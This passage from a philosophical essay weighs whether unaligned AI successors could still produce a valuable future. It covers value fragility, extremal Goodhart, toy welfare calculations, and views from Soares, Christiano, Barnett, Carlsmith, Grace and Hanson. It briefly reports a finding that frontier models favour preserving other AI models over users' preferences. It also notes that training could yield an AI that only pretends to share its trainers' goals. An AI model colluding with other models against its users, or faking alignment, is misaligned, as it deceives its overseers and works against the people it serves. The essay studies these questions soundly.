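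In the second parable, an AI engineer stops worrying because he values complexity and is sure the AI's values will be complex. The AI becomes superintelligent, burns every living thing for fuel, and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The shows are complex in the technical sense, since no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is watching them and the AI has no feelings. Soares says he is stating a position, not arguing for it, so the parables illustrate possible outcomes without giving evidence that they are likely.

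Soares hopes for a future as strange as any his critics hope for. If weird artificial or alien minds fill the future with kinds of fun that he struggles to understand, he would "consider that a win". He has also written that he wants humanity to meet aliens who strain its idea of what is good, and to have descendants whose goals would baffle him. The book's online resources likewise describe a future locked into the values of 21st-century humans as "outright dystopian". Soares and a critic who looks forward to the strange society would both be glad to see it and horrified by the puppet shows.

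The two sides disagree about whether the AIs that companies actually build would resemble a paperclip maximizer. In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky says that both sides would extend moral concern equally far, and that they differ in their empirical predictions about what would happen if someone ran a paperclip maximizer. This is nearly right, but hardly anyone disputes what a paperclip maximizer would do. His claim that agents with random goals would waste nearly all of the achievable value leaves the same question open, because training does not pick goals at random.

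Calling the dispute empirical doesn't answer the charge of bigotry either, since past bigots also made empirical claims. A fairer test is whether someone would change sides if the facts turned out differently. Soares passes this test, at least by his own account. In the discussion under his post, he wrote that he would be much more in favor of accelerating AI if he believed AIs would naturally come to hold broad cosmopolitan values.

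### Gaps in the reply

Yudkowsky and Soares refute the idea that cosmopolitanism comes automatically with intelligence, since a paperclip maker can be intelligent and coherent without it. Being human isn't enough to produce the attitude either, since Yudkowsky says that only some humans want to embrace many varieties of mind. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't show that being human is necessary. Other evolved species might be cosmopolitan, and whether minds with other histories tend to care even slightly about weaker beings is a separate factual question.

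The most important exception is AI trained on human writing. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that only human brains held the relevant standard, no machine could have explained it. The standard is no longer stored only in brains, because today's language models learn from enormous collections of human text. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that these collections express a great diversity of human perspectives, goals and values. They presumably include the kind of science fiction Yudkowsky read as a child, in which cosmopolitan heroes befriend mistreated aliens and AIs.

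But an AI can know about a value without holding it, so it would be a mistake to infer its sympathies from the range of what it has read. The paperclip maker could write a moving essay on the brotherhood of all sentient beings. Human writing is also full of contempt for strangers, and a model might learn that instead. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) predicts with high confidence that a sentient superintelligence would put its own needs above those of humans. It also cites 2026 work by Potter and colleagues in which current frontier models seem to rank preserving other AI models above human preferences. The prediction is speculative, and the finding is hard to interpret. A model that protects another model against its users' preferences may be favoring its own kind, or it may have learned from human stories about loyalty to care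 about something other than itself.

Soares also asks for more than his own hopes require. He wants AIs that care about sentience everywhere, however alien, as he does. But if the members of the strange society loved one another and had never thought about anyone else, their world would still be full of joy and long projects, and a cosmopolitan judge could be delighted with it. Their narrowness matters when other minds are within reach. The book's resources describe a "cosmic paradox of tolerance", in which people who want a diverse universe cannot hand control of it to a mind that would use its head start to stop other civilizations from existing. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a mature civilization might one day want some non-cosmopolitan aliens in it, with appropriate guardrails, but they rule out giving such a mind absolute power.

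### The opposing position, as Christiano describes it

In the comments under the post, Paul Christiano argued that Soares had misunderstood the people he was criticizing, such as Sutton and Hanson. Christiano did not object to the narrow claim that cosmopolitan values don't arise automatically. He also did not want AI to take over, since he thought a takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people.

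According to Christiano's summary of the opposing position, its supporters concede that humans and AIs probably want different things, and that from a human perspective it would be better if human wants prevailed. But they think we should not make huge sacrifices to ensure this, or try to create a society in which AIs serve humans forever. They argue that we would not want such treatment if the positions were reversed, and that we have gained from a similar turnover because our ancestors were open, perhaps by necessity, to changes in values that they would sometimes have preferred to prevent. Their argument does not require AIs to become cosmopolitan. According to Christiano, Sutton agrees that, other things equal, it would be better to hand over to uploaded human minds than to powerful AI.

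Soares accepted this as a fair summary and said he had aimed the puppet-show parable at one part of it. Christiano had suggested treating "paperclip" as a stand-in for a weird aim that means nothing to humans but came from the same kind of selection process as our own aims, so that an AI with such an aim looks more like a person in unfamiliar circumstances. Christiano thought the parable got its force from how silly the AI's values sound and from the AI killing everyone. But in the parable there is also nobody to see the shows. If an AI feels nothing, it is hard to say what it would mean for our situations to be reversed, because it has no situation from its own point of view. If it does have experiences, Christiano's argument is much stronger. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Quick takes*, assigns unaligned AIs a moral value comparable to that of humans largely because he expects them to be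 conscious, even if they do not share human preferences.

The argument from our ancestors is weaker than it looks as evidence that the next change in values would be good. We approve of the changes that produced us, but the beneficiaries of any change would approve of it, even a paperclip maker that replaced humanity. Past changes also took place among people who raised their successors and argued with them. Still, few of us think a medieval lord should have been allowed to fix his values forever, however much that harmed the people living under them. The argument therefore does support some limit on what one generation may do to preserve its values.

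Surrender will be more attractive to someone who thinks the only alternative is permanent slavery for AIs than to someone who thinks there is time to look for another option. Yudkowsky and Soares reject both options and recommend backing off from superintelligence until humanity is better able to choose what to create. Sutton, as Christiano understands him, sees the alignment community's plan as an attempt to build a slave society and finds it morally horrifying.

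### Where a value comes from and what it covers

The complaint and the reply both depend on the word "human", and environmental philosophers have spent decades separating two of its meanings. In *Must a concern for the environment be centred on human beings?*, Bernard Williams distinguishes who asks questions about conservation from whose interests the answers refer to. These are human questions because only humans on this planet can discuss them and adopt policies, and the answers must rest on values that humans can make part of their lives. The policies need not favor humans exclusively, but Williams concludes that a refusal to put humans at the center "must itself be a human refusal."

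The career of Edwin Pister, a California fishery biologist, shows how much the two meanings can differ. Callicott's *Intrinsic Value in Nature* (1995) tells how Pister and his allies fought all the way to the US Supreme Court to save the Devil's Hole pupfish, a thumb-sized desert fish that nobody would catch for sport or food. When people asked him what good it was, he eventually learned to reply, "What good are you?" Callicott holds that "value" is first of all a verb, so nothing has value unless someone values it. Pister's concern therefore had a human source, but he wanted the fish to survive for its own sake.

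A value can thus have a parochial origin and still apply universally. Hayward, another writer on environmental ethics, argues that every ethic is unavoidably human-centered to some degree, and that the faults people condemn as human-centeredness usually have little to do with concern for human interests as such. Work on AI already assumes that human values can apply beyond humans. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, requires weighing human prosperity against the flourishing of animals and lists the moral status of AI minds as an unresolved issue.

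People who care about every being whose life can go well or badly are not bigots, even if that concern evolved in one species of ape on one planet. The charge of bigotry would fit someone who understood the strange society and still gave its joys no weight because they were not human. Some people defend that kind of loyalty, but Yudkowsky and Soares are not defending it.

The same distinction limits what the reply can prove. We first found the cosmopolitan attitude in human beings, but that is a fact about its origin and doesn't show that a successor must inherit the attitude from us. The reflective moralist, for one, might reach it from a starting point that didn't depend on human ideas.

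Even a very broad value leaves some things out. Williams remarks that if we speak of the interests of HIV, those interests make no claim on us, and few cosmopolitans would disagree. A cosmopolitan who refuses to welcome a paperclip maker that feels nothing excludes it for a similar reason, because it has no experience that a welcome could improve. A paperclip maker that does feel something is a harder case, because a cosmopolitan might care about the machine itself and still be appalled by what it does to the galaxy.

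## Being valuable and producing value

When people ask whether a machine successor would be good, they may be asking whether it would be a moral patient, whose own life matters, or whether it would be trying to create a good world. These questions can have different answers. An AI that had feelings but cared only about making paperclips could be a moral patient, yet the world it was trying to create would not be a good one.

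A being can be valuable without producing a valuable future. This is easy to miss with humans because most people want themselves and their families to live well, so a world in which humans get what they want contains many good human lives. A conscious successor might not want more lives like its own. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, a thread that reopened discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, pointed out that a paperclip maximizer fills the universe with paperclips, not with paperclip maximizers. The commenter was willing to value the machine, but not to let it do as it likes unless we also value paperclips. The machine would use other maximizers only as tools, and would eventually turn them into paperclips too.

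According to *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), many experts now think there is a realistic possibility that AI systems will have welfare in the near future. If they are right, we will owe something to those systems, but we will still know very little about how they would use the resources of a galaxy.

The table sorts the four invented successors by both questions.

| | It aims at a good world | It does not aim at a good world |
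|---|---|---|
| Its own life matters | Strange society | Paperclip maker, if it has feelings |
| Its own life does not matter | Reflective moralist, if it has no feelings | Unfeeling explorer |

Two of the entries are conditional because the definitions leave open whether the paperclip maker and the reflective moralist feel anything. If the moralist does, it belongs beside the strange society, and if the paperclip maker doesn't, it belongs beside the explorer. A moralist without feelings is not a contradiction. It could conclude that happy lives are what matter and build habitats for creatures that can have them, without ever being happy itself. Nobody could do anything good for it, but it might still be the best successor of the four.

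The explorer's place is disputable. Yudkowsky imagined nearly the same being, an optimizer that makes genuine discoveries with nobody to enjoy them. He thought a universe without witnesses "might as well not be", though he admitted he did not know whether such a being was possible. Someone who thinks knowledge has worth even if nobody experiences it would move the explorer one column to the left.

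The strange society resembles us in that its members mostly want to go on loving one another and pursuing their projects, so giving them what they want means that more of their lives go well.

### Value that nobody aims at

Christiano thinks that an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences. In the discussion of his 2018 post on good successors, he added that people who don't see the AI getting what it wants as good in itself should not count on its goals happening to produce something they value. Even if the AI wanted a kind of object that turned out to be conscious and to have good experiences, he would expect too little good experience to matter much, because nobody would be optimizing for it.

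A successor would control an enormous amount of matter and energy. Its own mind would need only a small part of this, unless it wanted to be large. Anything else it didn't want for its own sake would exist only where it was useful, and an efficient successor would make as little of it as the job required, with the fewest resources. Any value this produced would be a by-product, like the heat from a steel mill that warms the street outside. A town that wanted warm houses would get far more heat by burning the same coal in stoves.

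Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) had already applied this thought to human futures. He described two possible sources of the future's value. In one, people whose lives matter want the best for themselves and bargain their way to a world that is good to live in. In the other, broadly altruistic people use their influence to make the world good. He expected the altruists to supply most of the value, even if they controlled only 1 percent of the resources.

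Christiano argues that self-interested people may build a fine world for themselves but have little motive to create as many new people as they could, and he thinks large populations are a huge source of value. They also have little motive to make sure that later generations are beings who enjoy life. The future might fill up with automation that experiences nothing, or with minds that crave survival and feel no joy, and self-interest would not lead such minds to make themselves happier. Christiano thinks only two things might prevent this. People might coordinate to avoid it, or it might be a law of nature that productive minds are happy, which he finds implausible.

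The 1 percent figure requires a strong assumption. If altruists hold 1 percent of the resources, they produce more than half of the value only if each unit of their resources does over 99 times as much good as a unit of anyone else's. Christiano's argument for a minimum shows only that this ratio is at least one, because altruists who did less good per unit than selfish people could simply start behaving selfishly. For any higher ratio he relied on judgment, and *Why might the future be good?* describes his answer on efficiency as "mostly vague hand-waving". He also assumed that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, which many people deny.

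Barnett observes that humans who create additional conscious beings seem most often to do so for some other purpose, such as eating meat. A farmed chicken's welfare is a by-product of someone's wish for cheap chicken, and it is often dreadful, as we would expect from Christiano's argument. Yet farmed animals greatly outnumber humans, because for now they are the cheapest way to turn grain into meat. So conscious beings can be numerous even when they are created only as tools, if they are the best tools available. A successor with far better engineering might have less use for such tools, unless skilled work turns out to require consciousness.

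### Three accounts of a good life

The by-product argument assumes that the paperclips themselves add no value. Whether that is true depends partly on what makes a life go well, and philosophers group their answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

Hedonists see value only in the paperclip maker's pleasure, and none in the unfeeling explorer. This fits the by-product argument, because the maker does not aim at pleasure and would give it up if a calmer mind could work faster.

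Objective-list theorists hold that some things, typically including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a being whether or not it enjoys or wants them. The strange society does well by this standard, because its members have love, art and projects that last for thousands of years. The paperclip maker has knowledge from its excellent science, but it has no friendships, since it keeps its bargains only while they benefit it. It is unclear how much its achievements count. Covering a thousand planets in paperclips would be very hard, but many people think an achievement's worth depends on the worth of its goal as well as its difficulty. Someone who values difficult problems for their own sake might rate its achievements more highly.

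The explorer has abundant knowledge and achievement but no feelings. Objective-list theorists disagree about whether anything can be good for a being with no point of view. Some philosophers think that every plausible version of all three theories requires sentience. If they are right, the explorer has wonderful achievements but no welfare. Objective lists also came from humans thinking about human lives, so they might leave out whatever is good about the eleven-partner bond in the strange society, and especially about dissolving it.

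On a desire theory, a life goes better the more its desires are satisfied. Of the theories of well-being, this one most easily allows that successors very unlike us could have good lives, because their desires need not resemble ours. On some versions, they may not even need to be conscious. Andreas Mogensen, a moral philosopher at Oxford, explained the reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Anything that can be benefited or harmed deserves some moral concern. If satisfying a being's desires benefits it, then a being with desires deserves concern. So if something without consciousness can have desires, it matters for its own sake. Mogensen does not quite accept the argument in this simple form, but he thinks its conclusion is at least an open possibility.

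The argument depends on what a desire is. Many philosophers have held that to desire something is to be motivated to do what one believes will bring it about. On this view, the explorer desires theorems, and companies have desires too. Mogensen notes that, on a mainstream view among people who study group agency, Microsoft literally wants things. But it is much less natural to think that Microsoft has a life that goes better when sales rise.

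Mogensen objects that this account makes reluctance impossible. It implies that someone who goes to a long, boring meeting because she has to is doing what she most wants. We can describe her sacrifice properly only if wanting, in the sense that matters for welfare, involves some positive emotion toward the thing wanted. The explorer does not want anything in this sense unless it can have emotions that it does not feel.

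Mogensen does not rule that out. He describes a driver whose steering fails at 60 miles an hour and whose attention goes entirely to stopping the car. She may not realize how terrified she was until afterward, when she finds her nails dug into the wheel. But he says none of his examples is decisive. His interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, pointed out that they involve people who are ordinarily conscious, and it is a further step to suppose that something never conscious could be afraid.

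### Whether a satisfied wish for paperclips counts

Suppose the paperclip maker is conscious and delights in paperclips, so that its desire for them meets even Mogensen's stricter test. On an unrestricted desire theory, satisfying that desire is good for the maker. Barnett defends this conclusion by comparing the desire with human ones. He does not think a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch is much more worthy, in itself, than an AI's desire for a paperclip. Either object may be silly, but getting it may still benefit whoever wants it.

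Desire theorists who add up welfare across beings would count a galaxy full of paperclips as one satisfied desire, that of the AI that wanted them, because paperclips have no desires. To produce more satisfied desires, the AI would have to create more beings that have desires, and it has no reason to create any beyond the workers it needs. Someone could claim that the AI's desire is a trillion times stronger than any human's, but it is hard to see how to test this. The AI has no competing desires, but it does not follow that its one desire is intense.

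Derek Parfit raised a different doubt about desire theories. He imagined meeting a sick stranger, hoping that she recovers, and never hearing of her again. If she does recover, his wish has come true, but it is strange to say that his own life has gone better. Many desire theorists therefore count only desires about one's own life. Most of the paperclips would lie in places the maker will never visit, so on this view they would do little to make its life better.

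The desires of beings who do not exist yet raise another problem. If creating a satisfied desire is always good, the most efficient way to improve the universe is to mass-produce minds that want something already true, such as for there to be more than one star. Few people would accept this as an ideal future. But if new desires do not count, the strange society's future generations add no value, no matter how happily they live.

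In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism, the view that satisfying everyone's preferences is the only good. He thinks it fails in cases involving paperclippers, possible people and, above all, sadists. But he wants other agents' preferences to carry some weight in themselves. If aliens do not want to be killed, that is already a reason not to kill them.

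He illustrates the point with an invented sect, the humans-who-like-paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and spend their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in boxes in their garages. Their neighbors have no more business interfering with them than with a stamp collector. Carlsmith would extend much the same tolerance to a peaceful civilization of paperclippers that contained no suffering and little happiness, and thinks a powerful visitor who preferred fun to paperclips should mostly leave them alone.

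The neighbors can respect the hobby without thinking that the boxes improve the world, and they can believe that the money would have done more good elsewhere. Likewise, we can owe something to a being with strange wishes without wanting those wishes to govern a galaxy. The sect also fills only its own garages, while a successor has the main say over everyone's future. People who would defend the sect's right to its boxes can therefore consistently oppose giving it that much power.

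### Barnett and the reply from his commenters

In a 2024 post, Barnett appeals to preference satisfaction to challenge the assumption that a future run by unaligned AIs would be worth little. Total utilitarians want as much welfare as possible, whether or not it belongs to humans. Both aligned and unaligned AIs will have preferences and will presumably satisfy many of them. Alignment therefore changes which preferences get satisfied, but Barnett sees no obvious reason why it should change how much satisfaction there is.

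Barnett considers two reasons alignment might still matter to a utilitarian. The first is that aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious. He doubts this, partly because he thinks consciousness arises fairly readily in complex minds. Humans and octopuses both seem to have it, though their last common ancestor was a very primitive worm that lived over 500 million years ago. The second is that aligned AIs might inherit a human wish to create more happy beings. Barnett replies that few humans have that wish, and that most spend their money on comfort for themselves and their families. The conclusion he draws from this about the value of alignment depends on several further questions about unaligned AIs.

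A commenter who works on AI safety objected that Barnett was looking for value in the wrong place. The commenter argued that, over a long future, some people will reflect on their values and try to create lives that are as good as possible. Computation used for that purpose could hold enormously more value than computation that merely runs an economy, so it would outweigh everything else even if it used a small share of resources. Christiano made the same argument in 2013 about cities instead of computers.

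Barnett answered that he had not meant to limit value to the minds doing the work. Consumption includes whatever people buy to satisfy their preferences, and one thing they want is to be happy. If an AI gives itself an intensely good experience for selfish reasons, he argued, a utilitarian should value it as much as if the AI had given it to someone else. The commenter replied that selfish beings would not make many more of themselves, noting that there are only about ten billion humans, a tiny population for a galaxy. He also expected AIs trained by current methods to want certain outcomes in the world without particularly wanting good experiences of their own. Barnett thought the small human population helped his case, since a far larger population of unaligned AIs, each consuming less, might contain more welfare.

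Barnett is right that the by-product argument does not apply to selfish pleasure. A being that wants to be happy is aiming at something valuable, even if it cares about nobody else. The argument applies to successors whose goals include neither their own happiness nor anyone else's, such as the paperclip maker. The disagreement therefore depends on whether unaligned AIs would want good experiences for themselves and whether they would want many beings to have them. An AI that wanted copies of itself everywhere would fill space with minds, while one that wanted to grow as much wheat as possible would fill it with wheat. Neither Barnett nor the commenter offers direct evidence about which goals training produces.

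### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much depends on the successor's aim. Let s be the share of a successor's resources that goes to running conscious beings, and let w be the welfare those beings get per unit of resources, as a fraction of the most that any beings could get. If only welfare matters and it adds up across beings, the successor's future is worth s × w times as much as the best achievable future. The figures below are invented for illustration.

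| Successor | Share spent on conscious beings (s) | Welfare per unit, against the maximum (w) | Part of the best future achieved (s × w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maker | 1% | one tenth | 0.1% |
| Paperclip maker with happier workers | 1% | one fifth | 0.2% |
| Paperclip maker with many more workers | 50% | one tenth | 5% |
| Strange society | 50% | one fifth | 10% |

The strange society does 100 times as well as the paperclip maker. Its better lives account for a factor of 2, and the larger share of resources it spends on them for a factor of 50. Making the maker's workers as happy as the society's members would close very little of the gap, but employing far more workers would close most of it.

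The share depends mainly on what the successor wants. The paperclip maker can't turn matter into paperclips while that matter is running a worker, so it will keep its workforce as small as it can, and when the raw material runs out it has a reason to recycle the workers too. Even 1 percent may be too high for the long run, though it would be too low if making paperclips took most of the universe's lifetime and skilled work required consciousness, as someone who shares Barnett's view of complex minds might suspect. The strange society values living those lives for its own sake, so it has no such reason to limit their number.

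Welfare per unit of resources can matter more than the share of resources spent on living, if the gaps in welfare are wide. The commenter on Barnett's post guessed that two beings both trying to create good experiences might disagree so much about what is best that one would judge the other's efforts easily 100 times less efficient. If the strange society spent half its resources on living, but its lives contained only one five-hundredth of the achievable welfare, its future would be worth 0.1 percent of the best one, the same as the paperclip maker's. Judging its future therefore requires some idea of how good its lives are, even if we are confident about the share of resources spent on them.

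The same formula applies to Christiano's altruists. If they controlled 1 percent of a human-run future and used it perfectly, their share alone would achieve 1 percent of the best future, ten times as much as the paperclip maker and a tenth as much as the strange society. Everyone else's enjoyment would add to this. With these figures, a large population that simply enjoys its own life does better than a tiny group of perfect altruists, so Christiano's conclusion depends on self-interested people leaving most resources in forms that benefit nobody.

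These percentages are shares of the best possible future's value, so even a small one can be a vast amount. If the best future held 10²⁴ good lives, 0.1 percent of its value would equal that of 10²¹ good lives, or about ten billion for every human who has ever lived. Someone who doesn't think value keeps growing in proportion to the number of lives might be content with that, provided the workers' lives are good. If the workers suffered, the same arithmetic would give a loss.

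## How much of human value a successor must share

A successor can want a good world and still leave out much of what humans care about. The strange society has love and long projects, but perhaps nothing that a human would recognize as humor or justice. Such gaps could make the future slightly worse or nearly worthless, depending on how fragile value is. Value fragility is the claim that a future strongly optimized for slightly wrong values is worth little by the right ones. If the claim is true, a successor that shared nine tenths of our values might do hardly any better than the paperclip maker.

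### Yudkowsky's three deletions

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile by imagining it with a single part removed and asking what kind of future would result.

Suppose a mind has every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It works out which experience is best and replays it until the end of time. A second mind wants all the feelings humans most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels as though it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things, and even its sense of novelty is false. A third mind lacks only the value that humans place on experience itself, which makes it much like the unfeeling explorer.

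Yudkowsky thinks each of these deletions would ruin the future. He claims that more than one possible deletion would do so, but not that every one would. He doesn't offer the examples as proof, since he says the full defense relies on 75 percent of his earlier blog posts.

Yudkowsky's three examples are not equally bad on every view of what matters. A hedonist would be content with the endless replay and the deluded mind, provided both felt good enough, and would call only the explorer's future worthless, because it contains no experience. Someone who also values friendship and knowledge would regard the deluded mind as a terrible waste. But the mind would still feel pleasure, and few people would say that this future was no better than a universe of paperclips. The replay is harder to judge. If the millionth repetition is as good for the mind as the first, the total value may be enormous.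 If an exact repetition adds nothing, the whole future is worth one excellent experience, which is almost nothing compared with what the same resources could have produced. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about all three has to hold that the worth of everything else depends on variety, reality and experience.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect intelligence to give a successor a human value it lacks, just as more thought would not reform Street's coherent Caligula. Whether a successor would develop something like boredom anyway, because variety is useful, is a separate factual question.

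### Extremal Goodhart

A more general argument for fragility starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. If a government rewards schools for exam results, teachers drill pupils for the exam, and the results no longer show how much the pupils understand. Extremal Goodhart is the version that applies when optimization is very strong.

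Suppose a successor pursues M, a slightly wrong measure of a world's true value, V. In the worlds people have lived in, M and V rise and fall together, so a weak successor, which can choose only among similar worlds, gets a good deal of V by pursuing M. A powerful successor can choose among all physically possible arrangements of matter, and almost none of them resemble anything in human history. Whatever made M follow V in familiar worlds may be missing there. If so, even the highest possible M would not be evidence about a world's V, and our best estimate of its V would be the average over all possible worlds. That average is about zero, because a random arrangement of matter is mostly gas and rubble.

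Suppose a successor measures joy by laughter. The evenings with the most laughter are usually among the happiest, so a host who wanted more laughter would probably make the guests happier. But a successor that could rearrange a planet would get far more laughter by playing recordings of it through loudspeakers, which wouldn't require anyone to be happy.

Whether a small error in a successor's values has large effects depends on what "small" means. Suppose the successor's measure of value, M, differs from ours, V, by at most ε in every possible world. Let w_M be the world with the highest M, and w_V the world with the highest V. Then V(w_M) ≥ M(w_M) − ε ≥ M(w_V) − ε ≥ V(w_V) − 2ε, so a successor that pursues M loses at most 2ε. A small error can therefore have large effects only if M is nearly right in familiar worlds but badly wrong in some unfamiliar ones, as a measure based on laughter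 would be. Finding that an AI's values closely match ours today would not settle whether they would still match in situations that nobody has met.

The size of the rare errors also matters. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models optimization as selection for high values of a goal plus an independent error, M = V + E. If the errors follow a bell curve, they are "light-tailed", meaning enormous ones almost never happen. A very high M then comes partly from a high V, and it is safe to optimize as hard as possible. For example, if V and E are bell curves of equal spread, a world 10 points above average on M will typically be 5 above average on V, and a world 100 above on M will typically be 50 above on V. If the errors are heavy-tailed, extremely large ones are common enough to account for nearly all of the highest scores, and hard optimization produces worlds with about average V. The loudspeakers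 look like an error of this kind, since they outdo any party by a factor of millions. But nobody knows how to measure the tails of a future successor's errors, and the model assumes that errors are independent of V, which a successor's may not be.

### Five goods and 100 units

If a successor leaves something out, the damage depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose only five goods matter, say joy, friendship, knowledge, beauty and freedom, and a successor has 100 units of resources to divide among them. A judge could combine the amounts in at least three ways. If she multiplies them, the best possible score is 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 3.2 million. If she adds their square roots, so that each good has diminishing returns, the best possible score is 5 × √20, or about 22.4. If she adds the amounts themselves, every division scores 100.

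Suppose a successor ignores one of five goods and splits 100 units of resources evenly among the other four. It scores zero if the score is the product of the amounts of each good. If the score is the sum of their square roots, it gets 4 × √25 = 20, which is 89 percent of the best possible score. Under the same sum, a successor that cares about only one good gets √100 = 10, or 45 percent. The table gives these results, and those for some less drastic errors, as percentages of the best possible score.

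| What the successor does | Goods multiply | Square roots add | Goods simply add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one good half as much as each of the others | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Gives one good a tenth as much as each of the others | 27% | 95% | 100% |
| Ignores one good | 0% | 89% | 100% |
| Cares about only one good | 0% | 45% | 100% |
| Splits evenly among the five goods and paperclips | 40% | 91% | 83% |
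| Makes only paperclips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Yudkowsky's verdict on his three deletions fits the multiplying column. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, defends something close to multiplying. In its toy model, the value of a future is the product of several factors, each drawn at random and independently between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48. So a future better than most has about 7 percent of the value of an exceptionally good one. The low scores depend partly on the factors being independent. If one thing, such as how much the successor cares about getting things right, set all five factors to the same level, the average would be 1/6, more than five times as high.

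Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with the example of people whose lives go well in every respect except that they have chronic pain or severe depression. One such problem can bring an otherwise excellent life close to an ordinary one. But a person who has no ear for music or has never cared for sport can still live very well. The most plausible rule is probably a mixture, in which a few things multiply everything else and the rest add. Experience is the best candidate for a multiplier, because joy and friendship seem to need someone who feels them. A successor could then lack many human values with only a modest loss of value, as long as it had the few that the others depend on. The strange society meets this condition for experience, but the unfeeling explorer does not.

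The table also depends on how the successor combines goods for itself. A 1 percent error in its values can be ruinous if each added unit of a good is worth as much to it as the last, but harmless if each is worth less. Suppose the successor simply adds goods, and counts friendship as worth 1.01 units where every other good is worth 1. It then puts all 100 units of resources into friendship, because each unit does slightly more there than anywhere else, and a judge who adds square roots gives the result 45 percent. If it counts paperclips at 1.01 instead, it makes nothing else, and the score is zero under every rule. A successor with the same small bias toward friendship that adds square roots, as the judge does, would put about 20.3 units into friendship instead of 20, and hardly anyone would notice.

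### Omission and distortion

The table's first rows support an objection by Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) finds it odd to call value fragile because it doesn't survive having one component set to zero. By that reasoning, she says, human faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. But a machine that learns from many photographs doesn't leave out noses, and almost none of the portraits of invented people on one website of computer-generated faces have obvious anatomical errors. Someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Grace guesses that people concluded value was fragile when writing values down seemed closer to the plan, in 2009, and kept that conclusion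 after machine learning had changed the method.

Grace also asks for an example of a value system close enough to ours that training might produce it, yet disastrous when an AI carries it out. She suggests a slightly different concept of justice, or an AI that gives satisfaction slightly too much weight relative to joy, and doesn't see why either would be a catastrophe. A simple calculation partly supports her. Even if the AI valued the sum of the two goods and so abandoned joy altogether, someone who added their square roots would rate the result 71 percent as good as an even split, though someone who multiplied the two goods would rate it worthless.

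Grace's comparison with faces is weaker against extremal Goodhart. The website shows typical faces, drawn from the range its program was trained on. A closer comparison would be a search through every possible image for the one the program rated most face-like, and we shouldn't be confident that this image would look like a face. Her case is therefore strong for a successor that behaves as someone with roughly human values typically would, but uncertain for a successor that searches all possible worlds for the one its learned values rank highest.

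She concedes that training might also go wrong by producing an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to share its trainers' goals. Its real values could then be almost anything. That would be a serious danger, but it would not depend on value being fragile, since most values picked at random would fail even a very forgiving standard.

Grace adds that "human values" covers a range, because people would probably still differ somewhat after long reflection. A future shaped by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, in expectation, than one shaped by some other human. How bad that would be depends on how much value is lost through small differences between one human's values and another's.

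### The conditions Carlsmith adds

Carlsmith, who has examined value fragility at length, thinks it holds only under certain conditions, one of which concerns the values of the person judging the outcome. If she mainly wants to prevent suffering, a universe of rock or paperclips is close to ideal. The average possible world is therefore not worth zero to her, and a successor whose values differ from hers may do no harm.

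Another condition is that the successor optimizes intensely, and Carlsmith suspects that the usual example of paperclips makes this easy to miss. A paperclip maker would produce little that humans want even if it optimized weakly, because its goal is very different from human values. He suggests considering instead AIs that try to be helpful, harmless and honest but have slightly odd ideas of what these words mean. In everyday work such AIs might behave much as intended, and it is very unclear how much power they would need before their odd ideas mattered.

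He also questions whether every sophisticated mind has to be a maximizer with unlimited wants. A successor might care about keeping promises as well as about outcomes, or care mainly about the near future. It might get 99 percent of what it wants from a small amount of resources and need whole galaxies only for the last 1 percent. Even so, most of the resources will eventually go to whichever desire is hardest to satisfy. A successor with many decent, easily satisfied wants and one insatiable wish for paperclips might create a pleasant region the size of a solar system and turn everything else into paperclips.

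Fragility is also easier to avoid if the successor gives some weight to other beings' values for their own sake, which Carlsmith calls niceness. In the five-goods example, suppose the paperclip maker spent 1 of its 100 units on what the judge wants, divided evenly among the goods. If the goods simply add, the result is worth 1 percent of the best possible outcome. If their square roots add, it is worth 10 percent, because the first units of each good add the most value. If the goods multiply, it is worth one part in ten billion. The value of a little niceness therefore depends heavily on how the judge combines the goods. The successor would also have to understand what the judge wanted and not want the resources more for something else.

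Many people feel safer if power is shared among several successors. Carlsmith asks why this should help if none of them shares the values of the person judging them, and says he doesn't have a strong answer. If each successor received a slice of the universe and optimized it as hard as a lone successor would, the judge would see several worthless slices. One response to his essay compares this to a selfish person's position in ordinary society. Everyone else together is billions of times more powerful, yet laws and moral norms usually let that person keep a share and live tolerably. This is a good reason to expect sharing to protect people who already hold something, but it doesn't show that the successors would do anything better with the rest.

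### Descendants and ancestors

Humans also change, so the argument that value is fragile may count against our own descendants too. Hanson (2025) thinks it does, and that the case against AI therefore "proves too much". *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he takes to argue that a mind's evolution or training tells us little about what it will want in new conditions, and that joyful or otherwise valuable states are rare among possible minds. Hanson replies that neither claim is specific to machines. If we divide all future creatures who differ from us into a small "us" and a much larger "them", the same reasoning implies that we can't predict what "they" will want, that we should expect them to kill "us", and that neither group will be happy.

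People told Hanson that AI would change faster than humans and that human desires are less pliable than an AI's. He replied that culture also changes values quickly and makes humans quite pliable, and that how fast change happens in clock time matters less than how much the creatures experience.

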